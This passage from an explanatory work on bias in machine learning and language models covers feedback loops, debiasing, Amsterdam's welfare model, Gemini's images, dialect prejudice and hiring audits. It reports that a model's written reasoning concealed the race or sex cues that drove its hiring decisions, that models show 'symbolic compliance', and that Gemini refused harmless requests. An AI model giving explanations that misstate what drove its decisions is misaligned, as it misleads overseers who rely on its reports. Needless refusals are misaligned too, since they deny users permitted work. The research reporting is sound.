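*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a larger model, that bias can grow while general ability holds up. The researchers repeatedly trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on its own continuations of American news articles. They also reduced the share of left-leaning articles each round, to imitate a group of users who leave because the model serves them badly.

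After three rounds, the share of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning rose from 56% to 71%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.2% to 56.5%. When the researchers used human continuations and the same shrinking share of left-leaning articles, the right-leaning share rose to 60%. The change in the mix of articles therefore explains about 4 of the 15 points, and the model's own text probably explains most of the rest. The effect of the model's own text was much smaller when the researchers retrained the original model each round instead of the previous round's model. The right-leaning share then reached 65%, compared with 61% for human text.

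The same study found that the accuracy gap between easy and hard mathematics problems narrowed. As with the few-shot biographies, this was not an improvement, because the model was getting worse at mathematics overall.

These experiments show that a small skew can grow quickly when a model of up to 8 billion parameters trains mostly on its own output. They don't show how fast it would grow in a large commercial model, whose developer mixes human and synthetic text and filters both. A large share of human text should keep the growth small, according to Taori and Hashimoto's formula, but applying the formula requires knowing that share, and model-written text is hard to recognise. The theory also leaves out that people choose which outputs to post, that several companies' models add text to the web at once, and that the amount of such text changes over time. It is also hard to measure the growth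 by comparing successive commercial models, because developers change much else between versions.

### Synthetic data that reduces bias

A developer can weaken the loop by choosing the training data more carefully. When Wang, Cai and colleagues kept the original human text and all earlier rounds in the training set, the political skew grew more slowly but did not reverse. They got better results by selecting which synthetic text to train on. For each prompt, the model wrote several continuations, and software scored them on fluency and similarity to the article's real continuation. The researchers then drew more of the training examples from the group whose share was shrinking. On the news task, this reduced bias more than any of the four other methods they tried. However, the scoring requires the real continuation, and a developer who has that text could train on it instead.

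Synthetic data can also correct a skew already in the human data. Tiwald and Ebert (2021), in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, added a fairness constraint to a program that generates artificial records. Their version of a US census dataset kept the relationships between attributes but controlled for gender and racial bias. Both researchers worked for MOSTLY AI, a company that sells synthetic data, so they had an interest in the result. But van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, review several other methods that generate fair data from unfair records. They also cite studies in which adding synthetic examples improved predictions for small groups.

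The developer must still decide which fairness measure the generated data should satisfy, and satisfying that measure can make the data less useful for prediction. Van Breugel and van der Schaar also warn that a model trained on data that seem fair can still make unfair predictions. Preventing this requires knowing where the model will be used, which a dataset's publisher often doesn't know.

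## How correcting one bias can produce another

Adding a fairness constraint to synthetic data is a form of debiasing, a deliberate change meant to reduce a measured gap between groups. Developers can also debias real training data, the training process or the decisions of a finished model. Each method targets a gap that developers have chosen to measure in data they already have. Other gaps may stay the same or widen, and the correction may fail once the data change.

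### Three places to intervene

Some methods change the training data. The simplest deletes sensitive features, which does little if proxies remain. Another, reweighting, makes some examples count for more than others. Suppose an agency has 1,000 past cases from each of two groups, and investigators found errors in 600 cases from group A and 400 from group B. Half of all cases contain errors. Reweighting counts each group A case with an error as 500/600, or about 0.83, and each one without an error as 500/400, or 1.25. For group B, cases with errors count as 1.25 and those without as 0.83. In the weighted data, both groups have an error rate of 50%, so a feature that only indicates someone's group no longer helps the model predict errors.

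Other methods change what the model learns to minimise:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ, and a larger value narrows the gap but allows more prediction errors. One version, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second is correct.

The remaining methods change the model's decisions without changing the model. A developer can set a different threshold for each group, or reverse some decisions at random until the error rates match. This gives direct control over the result, but the organisation has to know each person's group when it decides, and the law may forbid using that information.

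Changing the data gives the developer the least control, because they still have to train a model on the changed data. Deho, Bewong and colleagues (*Is it Still Fair?*, 2024) applied one such method to bank fraud data and then trained several kinds of model on it. One kind was the fairest by equalized odds, another disadvantaged the group the method was meant to protect, and a third appeared to favour that group.

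### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used reweighting in Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

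Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examines the model in detail. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back the totals. It could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use sex, nationality or age, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Each label recorded whether the case had been worth investigating, a judgment the city admitted was partly subjective. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

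The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, or (1 − π) × FPR in the symbols used earlier. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden. The measure is also practical, because the city can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags.

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure:

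| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (1 − positive predictive value) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

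Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when the comparison covers everyone, and about 70% more likely when it covers only people who needed no investigation. An official who looked only at the flagged cases would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because more of the flags on them were wrong.

The city then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. This removed almost all the gap between these groups on the city's measure, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also closed. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process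 on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In mid-2023, the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the project in November, after spending an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for consultants. Caseworkers took over screening again, although the project had revealed that they too were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

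### Why the gaps may have reversed

The extra investigations probably resulted from a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients. If 7% of applicants were also worth investigating and nothing else had changed, correcting the odds as in the hospital example turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to get the 56% probability it intended.

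But this mismatch doesn't explain why the gaps changed direction. For nationality, it should have left non-Dutch applicants worse off, whereas in the pilot Dutch applicants were worse off. The first model's figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of Dutch ones had been worth investigating. If the reweighted model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group in such data, its false positive rates would be about 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. If the base rate then fell to 7% in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag about 32% of non-Dutch applicants and 25% of Dutch ones.

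Another possibility is that the reweighting overcorrected and made the model too lenient towards non-Dutch applicants. That does not easily explain why the gap between men and women also reversed, because the city had not corrected that gap and it was still there after the reweighting.

The applicants also differed from the people in the training data, whom officials had already singled out for investigation. In the pilot, the model scored everyone who applied. Having several past addresses might be a warning sign among people already under suspicion but mean little among applicants in general. The investigators' judgment may have mattered too. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they would have recorded fewer of the flags on those applicants as wrong. The gaps in the pilot ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' earlier gaps, which would make sense if the applicants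 or the investigators caused both.

Chance could also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the difference would not be statistically significant (z is about 1.4). With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would be just significant (z is about 2.1). Lighthouse Reports also compared people by several ages, two definitions of nationality and parenthood. With so many comparisons, one or two large gaps are likely to arise by chance.

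Different applicants and chance together most likely explain the reversal, and the reweighting may have added to the change by nationality. A single pilot can't settle the question, because its result depends on the setting as well as the model. Liu makes this point about Cook County, where the new model also did not make assessments fairer in the northern suburbs, because the old values there were already reasonably accurate. Amsterdam's project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating against real applicants in the meantime.

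### Debiased models on later data

Deho and colleagues tested whether debiasing lasts when people's features change. They compared seven methods, which adjust the data, the training objective or the decisions, on five datasets. Two described students on courses at an Australian university between 2015 and 2020, and the others concerned bank fraud, income and COMPAS scores. They trained models on the earliest data and tested them on two later periods. The income and COMPAS data had no dates, so they created the later periods by altering the most important features.

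None of the methods stayed both fair and accurate across all the datasets and measures, and their ranking changed over time. For one university course, a model trained on debiased data was the least fair by demographic parity in the first two periods but the fairest in 2020, when the pandemic had changed how students used the online learning system.

How much a group's features changed did not reliably predict the size or direction of the gap. On the other university course, the features changed more for the disadvantaged group in both later periods. That group's overall error rate was 6 percentage points higher than the other group's in the first of these periods and 7 points lower in the second. Monitoring only features can therefore show that something has changed, but not which group the change has harmed.

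The changes in ranking may be partly due to chance. The two courses had only 1,427 and 1,246 students over six years. The researchers trained each model on 200 random resamples of the early data, but tested all of them on the same later students. Their error bars therefore reflect variation in the training sample, but not in who enrolled in 2020.

Prejudice Remover, a method that changes the training objective, was relatively robust. On the bank data it stayed close to equalized odds throughout, with little loss of accuracy. But the bank data were an easy test, since their most important features barely changed and the groups had equal base rates. Deho and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison that found methods applied to decisions more robust, so there is no agreement on which type of method is most robust.

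Developers can also plan for change. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, 2022) presents Shifty, a method meant to keep a model fair when the make-up of the population changes. On data about university entrance exams and students' later success, Shifty avoided unfair bias where existing methods did not. This is encouraging, but a model can face other changes too. In Amsterdam, the way people entered the data also changed.

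### Must closing one gap widen another?

Lighthouse Reports compares the conflict between fairness measures to whack-a-mole. It claims that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will always widen the gap in selection rates, in the share of flags that are wrong, or both. This goes further than the theorems, which show only that the gaps can't all be zero unless prediction is perfect, and several gaps can still shrink together.

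Suppose a benefits agency screens 1,000 people from each of two groups. Errors occur in 100 applications from group A and 200 from group B, and the model gives group A needlessly high scores. The agency then raises the threshold for group A alone:

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 330 of 900 | 180 of 900 | 160 of 800 |
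| Selection rate | 42% | 26% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 37% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 79% | 69% | 50% |

Raising the threshold closes the gap in false positive rates. It also narrows the gap in selection rates from 10 points to 6 and the gap in the share of wrong flags from 29 points to 19. All three gaps shrink together because group A was worse off on each measure at the start.

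In Amsterdam, the fairness measures gave conflicting results even before the reweighting. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, and wrongly flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants tends to make the flags on that group even more reliable. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially after the reweighting. A more accurate model could have avoided this. If it had flagged 80% of the cases worth investigating and 10% of the remaining cases in each group, all four gaps in the earlier table would have been smaller than the first model's.

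### Groups left out of the correction

The first version of Smart Check had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants. Reweighting by nationality widened that gap. The city did not notice, because it had never checked whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports compared the versions before and after the reweighting, so this is better evidence of a side effect than the pilot is.

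The analysis doesn't identify the cause, but such side effects are easy to produce. Nationality was not one of the model's inputs, so the reweighting could only change how much each of the 15 features counted. If features common among non-Western applicants counted for less, others had to count for more, and some of those may have been common among parents. Retraining a model to improve its average performance can have a similar side effect. Updates to the veterans' hospital models, for example, helped men more than women.

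A correction can also miss people who belong to a particular combination of groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that Smart Check might still discriminate against women with a migration background. Suppose the model screens 100 people in each of four groups and wrongly flags 10 Dutch men, 20 Dutch women, 20 non-Dutch men and 10 non-Dutch women. The rate of wrongful flags is 15% for men, women, Dutch people and non-Dutch people alike. Separate audits by sex and nationality would show no gap, even though the model wrongly flags Dutch women twice as often as Dutch men.

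Checking every combination of characteristics soon requires more people than a pilot has. Five yes-or-no characteristics give 32 combinations, so 1,600 applications would average 50 people per combination. If the true rate of wrong flags were 15% in every combination, the measured rates would typically range from about 5% to 25% by chance alone. An auditor could search for the worst-affected combinations, but would need new data to confirm that the differences are real.

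### Levelling down

A developer can close a gap between groups by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one, an approach philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B. If the hospital raises group A's threshold until the model detects only 80% there too, it achieves equal opportunity. But the model then misses ten more cancers for every 100 patients with cancer in group A, and nobody in group B is better off.

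Most debiasing methods constrain only the size of the gap between groups, so they can level down, which means closing the gap by making predictions worse for the better-off group. This may be the easiest way to meet the constraint, and the method of Pleiss and colleagues does it deliberately. Amsterdam's reweighting gave more weight to Western applicants with errors and less to non-Western applicants with errors, so some of the improvement may have come from wrongly flagging more Western applicants.

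Harming the better-off group isn't levelling down if the other group gains. If a company gives ten of its 100 interviews to group B instead of group A, ten people in group B gain. In diagnosis, however, missing one patient's cancer usually benefits nobody. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticise fairness measures that treat a smaller gap as an improvement regardless of how it came about. They recommend setting minimum standards for each group instead. The hospital could, for example, require the model to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group. It could meet this standard by lowering group B's threshold, though this would cause more false alarms. It would have no reason to make the model worse for group A.

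### Gemini's historical pictures

Developers of systems that generate text or pictures can also reduce bias by giving the model instructions instead of retraining it. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 rewrote some requests that did not specify a person's appearance, to make the pictures more varied. Such instructions are quick to add and can counter a model's tendency to exaggerate majorities, such as by drawing almost every doctor as a man, but an instruction that helps with one request can be wrong for another.

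In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon posted pictures it had made of German soldiers of 1943 as people of colour, and of US senators of the 1800s as Black and Native American women. Only two Black men served in the Senate in that century, and no woman served until 1922. Later that month, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

Google's Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players or someone walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnic group. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan didn't describe the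 tuning in detail, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure came from added instructions and how much from training.

A test that measured only how varied the pictures were would have rated the historical ones highly. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), by Angelina Wang and colleagues, addresses this weakness in tests of language models. It argues that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. The military draft in the United States, for example, applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer about it for men and women is wrong.

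Researchers put about 16,000 questions from eight scenarios to ten models. They measured how often a model distinguished between groups when it should, and how often the distinctions it made were appropriate. Both measures are necessary because a model that always treats groups differently would do well on the first and badly on the second. They found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising real differences, a risk that also applies to anti-bias prompts.

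Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions of value. A developer can check an answer about the military draft against the law, and a picture of the Senate against the historical record. But no law or record determines how varied a set of pictures of "a doctor" should be. The set could reflect doctors in the user's country, doctors worldwide or the population as a whole, and each choice would give a different measure of bias.

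## Why language models show bias in some settings and not in others

COMPAS has one task, scoring defendants, so an auditor can collect the scores and compare them across groups. A single language model, by contrast, may screen CVs for one company, assess insurance claims for another and advise somebody buying a car, and each user words the request differently. An audit of one use may therefore reveal little about the others.

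Many requests don't state anyone's race or sex, but the text often contains proxies for them, such as names, pronouns, colleges, clubs and dialects, and a model can respond to any of these. Because the input is text rather than a table, it has no race column for a developer to delete.

### What training suppresses

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word of its training text and picks up the text's associations, including stereotypes. Then developers train it on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and on people's ratings of its answers (human feedback).

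The second stage removes much open prejudice. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences such as "We are…". Nearly all the models that had been through only the first stage wrote favourably about "us" and unfavourably about "them", but only some of those that had been through both stages did.

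Human feedback can only correct bias that raters notice. A rater will object to an answer that insults Black people, but someone rating a single piece of career advice can't tell that the model would have suggested a better job if the user had written in a different dialect.

Some overt stereotypes also survive, perhaps because raters don't find them offensive. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to write profiles of people, including their politics. One model, Command R+, showed a larger gap between men and women when the prompt stated the person's sex than when only a name indicated it. It described 70% of men and 18% of women as conservative when the sex was stated, compared with 25% and 4% when there was only a name.

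### Prejudice against a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training can leave hidden prejudice in place. The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with translations into standard American English. They put each text into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared how likely the model was to continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They found similar results with tweets in the two dialects that were not translations of each other.

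"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (2024) tested which adjectives 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated with speakers of African American English. The adjectives came from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they thought typical of ethnic groups. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than the associations with African Americans in any of the surveys. When the prompt named African Americans instead of using the dialect, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives.

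The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures show the direction of the bias but not the size of its effect in real use. The researchers also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the result.

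To see what human feedback had changed, they compared GPT-3, whose training did not include it, with GPT-3.5, whose training did. They rated the strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is statistically significant and the second is not. Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect. These models are now several generations old, so the study explains how overt prejudice can fall while prejudice against a dialect rises, but it doesn't describe current chatbots.

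### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

Names and single words can have a similar effect to dialect. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, it correctly answered 98% of the time that it couldn't tell. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) then gave GPT-4 and seven other models an indirect test, adapted from the implicit association test for people.

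The model receives a shuffled list of words and must write one of two labels after each. In one test, the labels were "boy" and "girl", and the list contained seven sciences and seven arts subjects. In a typical answer, GPT-4 paired five of the seven sciences with "boy" and five of the seven arts subjects with "girl". The score is

bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no stereotype, and a score of 1 means every word fits the stereotype. GPT-4 scored 1 on one list because it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found a bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the one for sexual orientation was positive.

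In a test of decision-making, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It recommended the white candidate for the executive post more often. Yet it treated groups almost the same when it answered 70 yes-or-no questions.

A model can show bias when choosing between candidates but not when rating them separately, because even a tiny difference in scores can decide a choice. Suppose a model gives one candidate 7.01 out of 10 and an equally qualified one 7.00. If everyone above 6 gets an interview, the difference has no effect, but if the model has to choose between the two, the first candidate always wins. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, found a disparity in models' choices between candidates that was not apparent when they rated each CV separately.

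The word test may exaggerate prejudice, because "black" and "dark" have negative uses that have nothing to do with people. It also leaves no room for deliberation, and many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated it on 15 of the stereotypes with and without such reasoning:

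| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut Claude's implicit bias score by more than two thirds. The changes for Gemini and Llama are not significant, and the fall in the first row is harder to interpret because the two scores come from different models. So newer methods can reduce implicit bias, but not in every model.

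Apsel and Jones found that reasoning did not similarly weaken the associations of neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Among the stereotypes, the link between race and guilt weakened most and the one between skin tone and unpleasantness least. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when a model has been trained to treat the topic as a stereotype. The word "dark" in a list of adjectives is a weaker sign of a stereotype than a question about race and guilt.

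### Hiring audits that point in opposite directions

Even the group that models favour varies from one hiring test to another. In a paired-résumé audit, researchers change only the name or a similar detail on thousands of résumés and compare the results.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. They found that the models preferred white-associated names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a review of such studies, that these models favoured female-associated names in 11.1% of cases.

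Later audits reached different results. An and co-authors (2025) had five models assess about 361,000 fictitious CVs. The models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings, asking whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended interviews for candidates with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than for those with Black names. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

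| Audit | Task | Models | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank CVs by similarity to a job description | Three embedding models | White |
| An and co-authors | Assess CVs | Five chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Women; Black men did worse |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview | GPT-3.5 | White, male |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview | 13 models from 2024 to April 2026 | Mostly Black and female, or neither |
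| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Five chatbots | Male |

The choice of model accounts for part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues suggest that models first copied the preference for white names in their data, and that training after the first stage led them to favour minority names and then moved them towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern: GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. But the study didn't test the effect of training directly, and GPT-3.5 was its only evidence about older models. An and co-authors found that the models they tested, including GPT-3.5, favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points.

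All these gaps are small for any one applicant. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the pairs. An employer with a few hundred applicants probably couldn't detect a two-point gap, but the same gap could affect many people if thousands of employers used the model. Gao and colleagues point out that a preference for Black or female names is also unequal treatment.

### How the task and the wording matter

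The same kind of model can favour women in one task and men in another. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. In the interview test, by contrast, no model from 2024 or later significantly favoured men. One possible reason is that a salary estimate is partly a forecast of what employers pay, and employers still pay women less than comparable men.

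The male and female CVs differed in how they described the candidates, as well as in names and pronouns. Male versions used words such as "decisive" and female versions used words such as "empathetic", to reflect how people often describe men and women. In a further test on 300 CVs, the researchers swapped these descriptions between the sexes. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An audit that changed only the names would not have measured the effect of the descriptions.

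Bias can also appear in a model's rankings but not its scores, or the reverse. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, Botelho and Wang (2026) had GPT evaluate identical startup pitches 26,000 times, changing only the founder's name. GPT didn't systematically give women or minority founders lower scores. It avoided ranking them last but was no more likely to rank them first. Suppose five founders with equally good pitches each have a 20% chance of each place. If one founder's chance of coming last falls to 10% and the chance of coming first stays at 20%, that founder is only more likely to place in the middle, which doesn't help if only the winner gets funding.

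Botelho and Wang call this symbolic compliance, meaning that the model avoids open discrimination without changing how it evaluates. The rankings alone are weak evidence for this, because founders with identical pitches should have equal chances of winning. Stronger evidence comes from a second set of experiments, in which GPT also received assessments that imitated a biased human evaluator. It corrected them more readily when they referred openly to the founder's identity than when the same bias was phrased as neutral business criticism, though even its corrections of open bias were limited. CUHK Business School describes a similar split in other research, where models favoured women founders in straightforward ratings but leaned towards the stereotype when asked to analyse a business with formulas, as an investor would.

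Even within one task, a model's bias sometimes depends on what information the prompt includes. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) had six models assess 1,388 vehicle claims, varying whether the prompt included the claimant's name and a description of the accident. No model treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt included both, but GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did under other combinations. Most of the bias in the study concerned claimants who were non-binary or whose gender the prompt didn't state, so an audit that compared only men and women would have missed it.

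A bias can persist across many wordings of a prompt. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models including GPT-4 for advice about named people, for example in negotiations over the price of a car. The advice disadvantaged people with names common among racial minorities and women, and Black women most of all. The pattern was consistent across 42 prompt templates. An auditor can't know in advance whether a result depends on the wording, so testing a single prompt isn't enough.

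### Realistic details and anti-bias prompts

An employer that uses a chatbot can't retrain it but can add an instruction not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this works, at least with short, artificial prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still works with more realistic prompts.

In one study, researchers wrote four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and had models decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or sex. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. The researchers then kept the same anti-bias instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial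 gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause.

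The effects of different details were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the gap in the Meta setting disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Arithmetic may explain part of the effect of stricter selection. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve and a name raises a candidate's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The name then raises the acceptance rate by about a quarter of a percentage point if the model accepts 99% of applicants, about 2 points if it accepts 10%, and about 4 points if it accepts half. But this doesn't explain why company details had such a large effect.

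The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who reads such explanations will find plausible reasons for each decision, and can detect the bias only by comparing decisions on candidates who differ only in race or sex.

Removing names from CVs doesn't fully prevent bias. In tests with anonymous CVs that listed membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from mostly white ones.

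Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about one group and for texts about the other, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that indicates race or sex. They then moved every text to the midpoint, b, between the two groups:

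v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the text's position along that direction. If texts about women average 6 and texts about men average 2, the midpoint is 4. The edit subtracts 2 from a text at 6 and adds 2 to a text at 2, so both end up at 4. It leaves the rest of the representation unchanged.

This reduced all gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1, including those that came from colleges. It also lowered scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial chatbots don't have. The hiring test was also simpler than real hiring, since the prompts typically contained no detailed job description.

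### Bias that returns during a conversation

Most tests use a single question, but people often talk to a chatbot for many turns. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in conversations that started from 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user, steering the conversation towards the stereotype without stating it and adapting each question to the previous answer. It also judged whether each reply supported the stereotype.

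For comparison, the researchers asked about each stereotype directly in a single question. They also ran an older test with scripted users, one version of which plants false claims about a group early in the conversation. The table gives the share of questions or five-turn conversations with at least one biased reply, for three of the models:

| Model | Single direct question | Adaptive conversation | Scripted conversation with false claims |
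|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 20% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13% | 18% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 19% | 91% |

A model is more likely to give at least one biased reply in a five-turn conversation than when answering a single question, because it replies five times. Llama gave biased replies to 4.2% of single questions. If each reply in a conversation had the same chance of being biased, 19% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one biased reply, which is what the researchers found. The higher figure doesn't show that Llama became more biased during a conversation. Across the models, the share of biased replies at each turn rose and fell without a clear trend.

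When the researchers extended the conversations to ten turns, another 8% to 11% of them had their first biased reply after the fifth turn. Bias also returned after unbiased replies in 5% to 10% of all conversations. A test that stops after one unbiased reply, or after five, would miss these cases. A separate safety filter also let some biased replies through, possibly because the simulated users avoided openly offensive language.

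The exact rates depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed only moderately well with the majority verdict of three of the researchers, who labelled 125 replies by hand (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Five of the six models tested were fairly small, and the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was a light version of a commercial model.

### An audit with 1.9 billion data points

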